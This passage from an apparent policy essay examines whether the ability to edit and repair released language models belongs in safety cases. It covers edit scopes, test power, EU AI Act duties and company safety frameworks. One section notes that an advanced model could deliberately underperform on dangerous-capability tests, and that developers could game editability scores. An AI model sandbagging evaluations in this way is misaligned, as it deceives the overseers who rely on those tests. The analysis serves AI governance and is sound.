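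Buhl and colleagues allow a middle course, in which a safety case states in advance which changes it covers. Their illustrative case includes a buffer for the capabilities a model might gain from further training, measured partly as a percentage of the computing power used in pretraining. Such a limit may be sensible for capability gains but would work badly for edits, because an edit made with ROME uses negligible computing power and can still ruin a model.

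A better scope would specify the editor, the layers it may change, the kinds of request it may carry out and the largest total change to the weights. Before release, the developer would make many trial edits within those limits and show that the important test results stayed within a set tolerance. After release, the developer would run a shorter set of tests for each edit, and the full set after any failure or a fixed number of edits. An edit outside the limits, such as one meant to change what the model refuses, would need a new review.

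Tests with few prompts can easily miss a small decline in safety. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported a rise in unsafe answers from 12.3% to 14.0%. A tester would need about 6,200 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same prompts for both versions would reduce the number, but a check with 200 prompts would still be of little use.

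Each edited version should also be compared with the version that reviewers originally approved. If the test allows each edit to raise the rate of unsafe answers by half a percentage point over the previous version, 20 edits can all pass and still raise it by ten points.

The EU AI Act has a similar arrangement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. After a "substantial modification", a system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment. A list of permitted edits with test results for each kind would follow the same logic, although the exemption was not written for occasional corrections to a finished model.

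### Would developers game an editability score?

Companies would have good reason to choose easy tests of editability. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose dangerous tasks that the model does badly. When testing repair, a company could similarly choose faults that the editor handles well. It could report thousands of successful corrections to short facts, each with a one-word answer, and never try to correct a behavioural fault. When testing removal, it could choose weak attacks.

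Developers could also train a model specifically to pass the test, as they could with tests of belief depth. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that an advanced model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Failed attempts to recover those abilities would then wrongly suggest that they were gone.

This is an argument against relying on one published score, but editability is still worth measuring, because without measurements a developer can simply assert that it would fix any problem that came up. Buhl and colleagues note that fixed rules can leave loopholes, and that a reviewer who relies on judgment may accept an inadequate case. Combining rules with judgment would make cheating harder. The rules could set a minimum for each measure, while an outside group chose the faults and attacks and kept them secret until the test.

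Clymer and colleagues also recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" explaining why the system might be dangerous. The inquiry into the crash of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, similarly called for safety cases to concentrate on possible failures. In a risk case about editability, outside experts would look for faults that the developer can't repair and attacks that its tests left out.

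To address the conflict between the roles, the tools that testers use to attack the removal should include any editor that the developer uses to demonstrate repair. Otherwise, the developer could demonstrate repair with its best editor in one part of the safety case and assume in another that attackers have only weak ones.

### Do closed weights settle the conflict?

For ordinary corrections to a hosted chatbot, keeping the weights private is probably the best available answer. In most cases, the developer's engineers can then edit the model easily, and outsiders can't edit it at all.

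Counting editability in a safety case shifts the burden of the argument from the model to the company's security, because the company cannot later repair a stolen copy. The safety case would have to treat theft, fine-tuning by customers and a later release of the weights as changes of scope.

Keeping weights closed is also not an option for developers who want to publish them. Youssef and colleagues propose "conditionally editable" models, in which any edit would damage general abilities unless the editor used a private key held by the developer or trusted partners. They describe this as a research direction and acknowledge that it may be difficult. The key could be stolen, and the protection would have to withstand full fine-tuning as well as the familiar fact-editing methods. Current tamper-resistant methods have not done so reliably.

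For dangerous knowledge, the conflict may be less severe than it first appears, because the developer wants some edits to be easy, such as correcting an official's name, and others to be hard, such as restoring instructions for growing a pathogen. A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or delete the module containing it before release, and leave the rest of an open model as editable as any other. This doesn't help against misinformation or bias, because a saboteur changes the same kind of ordinary fact that an honest user wants to correct. In those cases, verifying the copy seems more promising than making the model resist every edit.

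### What companies do now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

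OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) covers research, internal use and public release. Its summary of the company's approach lists model alignment, sandboxing (running models in isolated environments), blocking safeguards and monitoring, but not editing or the ability to repair a released model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place offline and that a research job's output stops within 35 seconds of an order. These measures help OpenAI stop a model quickly, but correcting it is a separate task.

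OpenAI also has a framework for meeting European and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's incident teams assess the cause, scope and impact of a problem and act to contain it. The company must update its documents if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Under the rule as described, an edit that slightly weakened refusals without adding any capability might not trigger an update.

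Other companies' policies have similar priorities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development under certain conditions, test models at their full capability, set a timetable for evaluations and update the policies. A developer could meet all of these without showing that it can repair a model.

Anthropic concluded in its risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In its October 2026 review of the report, METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is essentially an inability argument, and it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic could edit out a misaligned tendency. It will get weaker as models improve, and Buhl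 and colleagues expect developers to need other arguments when that happens.

Tests run before open-weight releases come closest to measuring editability, though from an attacker's perspective. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. This is the right kind of test for an inability argument because it allows for outsiders changing the weights. But it measured dangerous abilities, not how easily someone could insert false facts or a hidden trigger.

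### What European law requires

The EU AI Act comes closer to the repair role. A provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

Both duties require an outcome but not a particular method. A provider can comply by adding a filter or withdrawing the product, and neither duty requires the provider to show before release that it could correct the weights. A recall would have little practical effect on existing copies of a model whose weights are public.

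Article 15(5) of the Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. Youssef and colleagues cite it as an exception, since most of the AI rules they looked at concern training and its data. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not automatically cover a general-purpose model that someone downloads and edits.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards sufficiently robust against adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider releases the model. A removal claim could help meet this demand for tamper resistance. The Code has no matching test of whether the provider can make a precise repair. It sets deadlines of days for the first report of a serious incident, but none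 for correcting the model.
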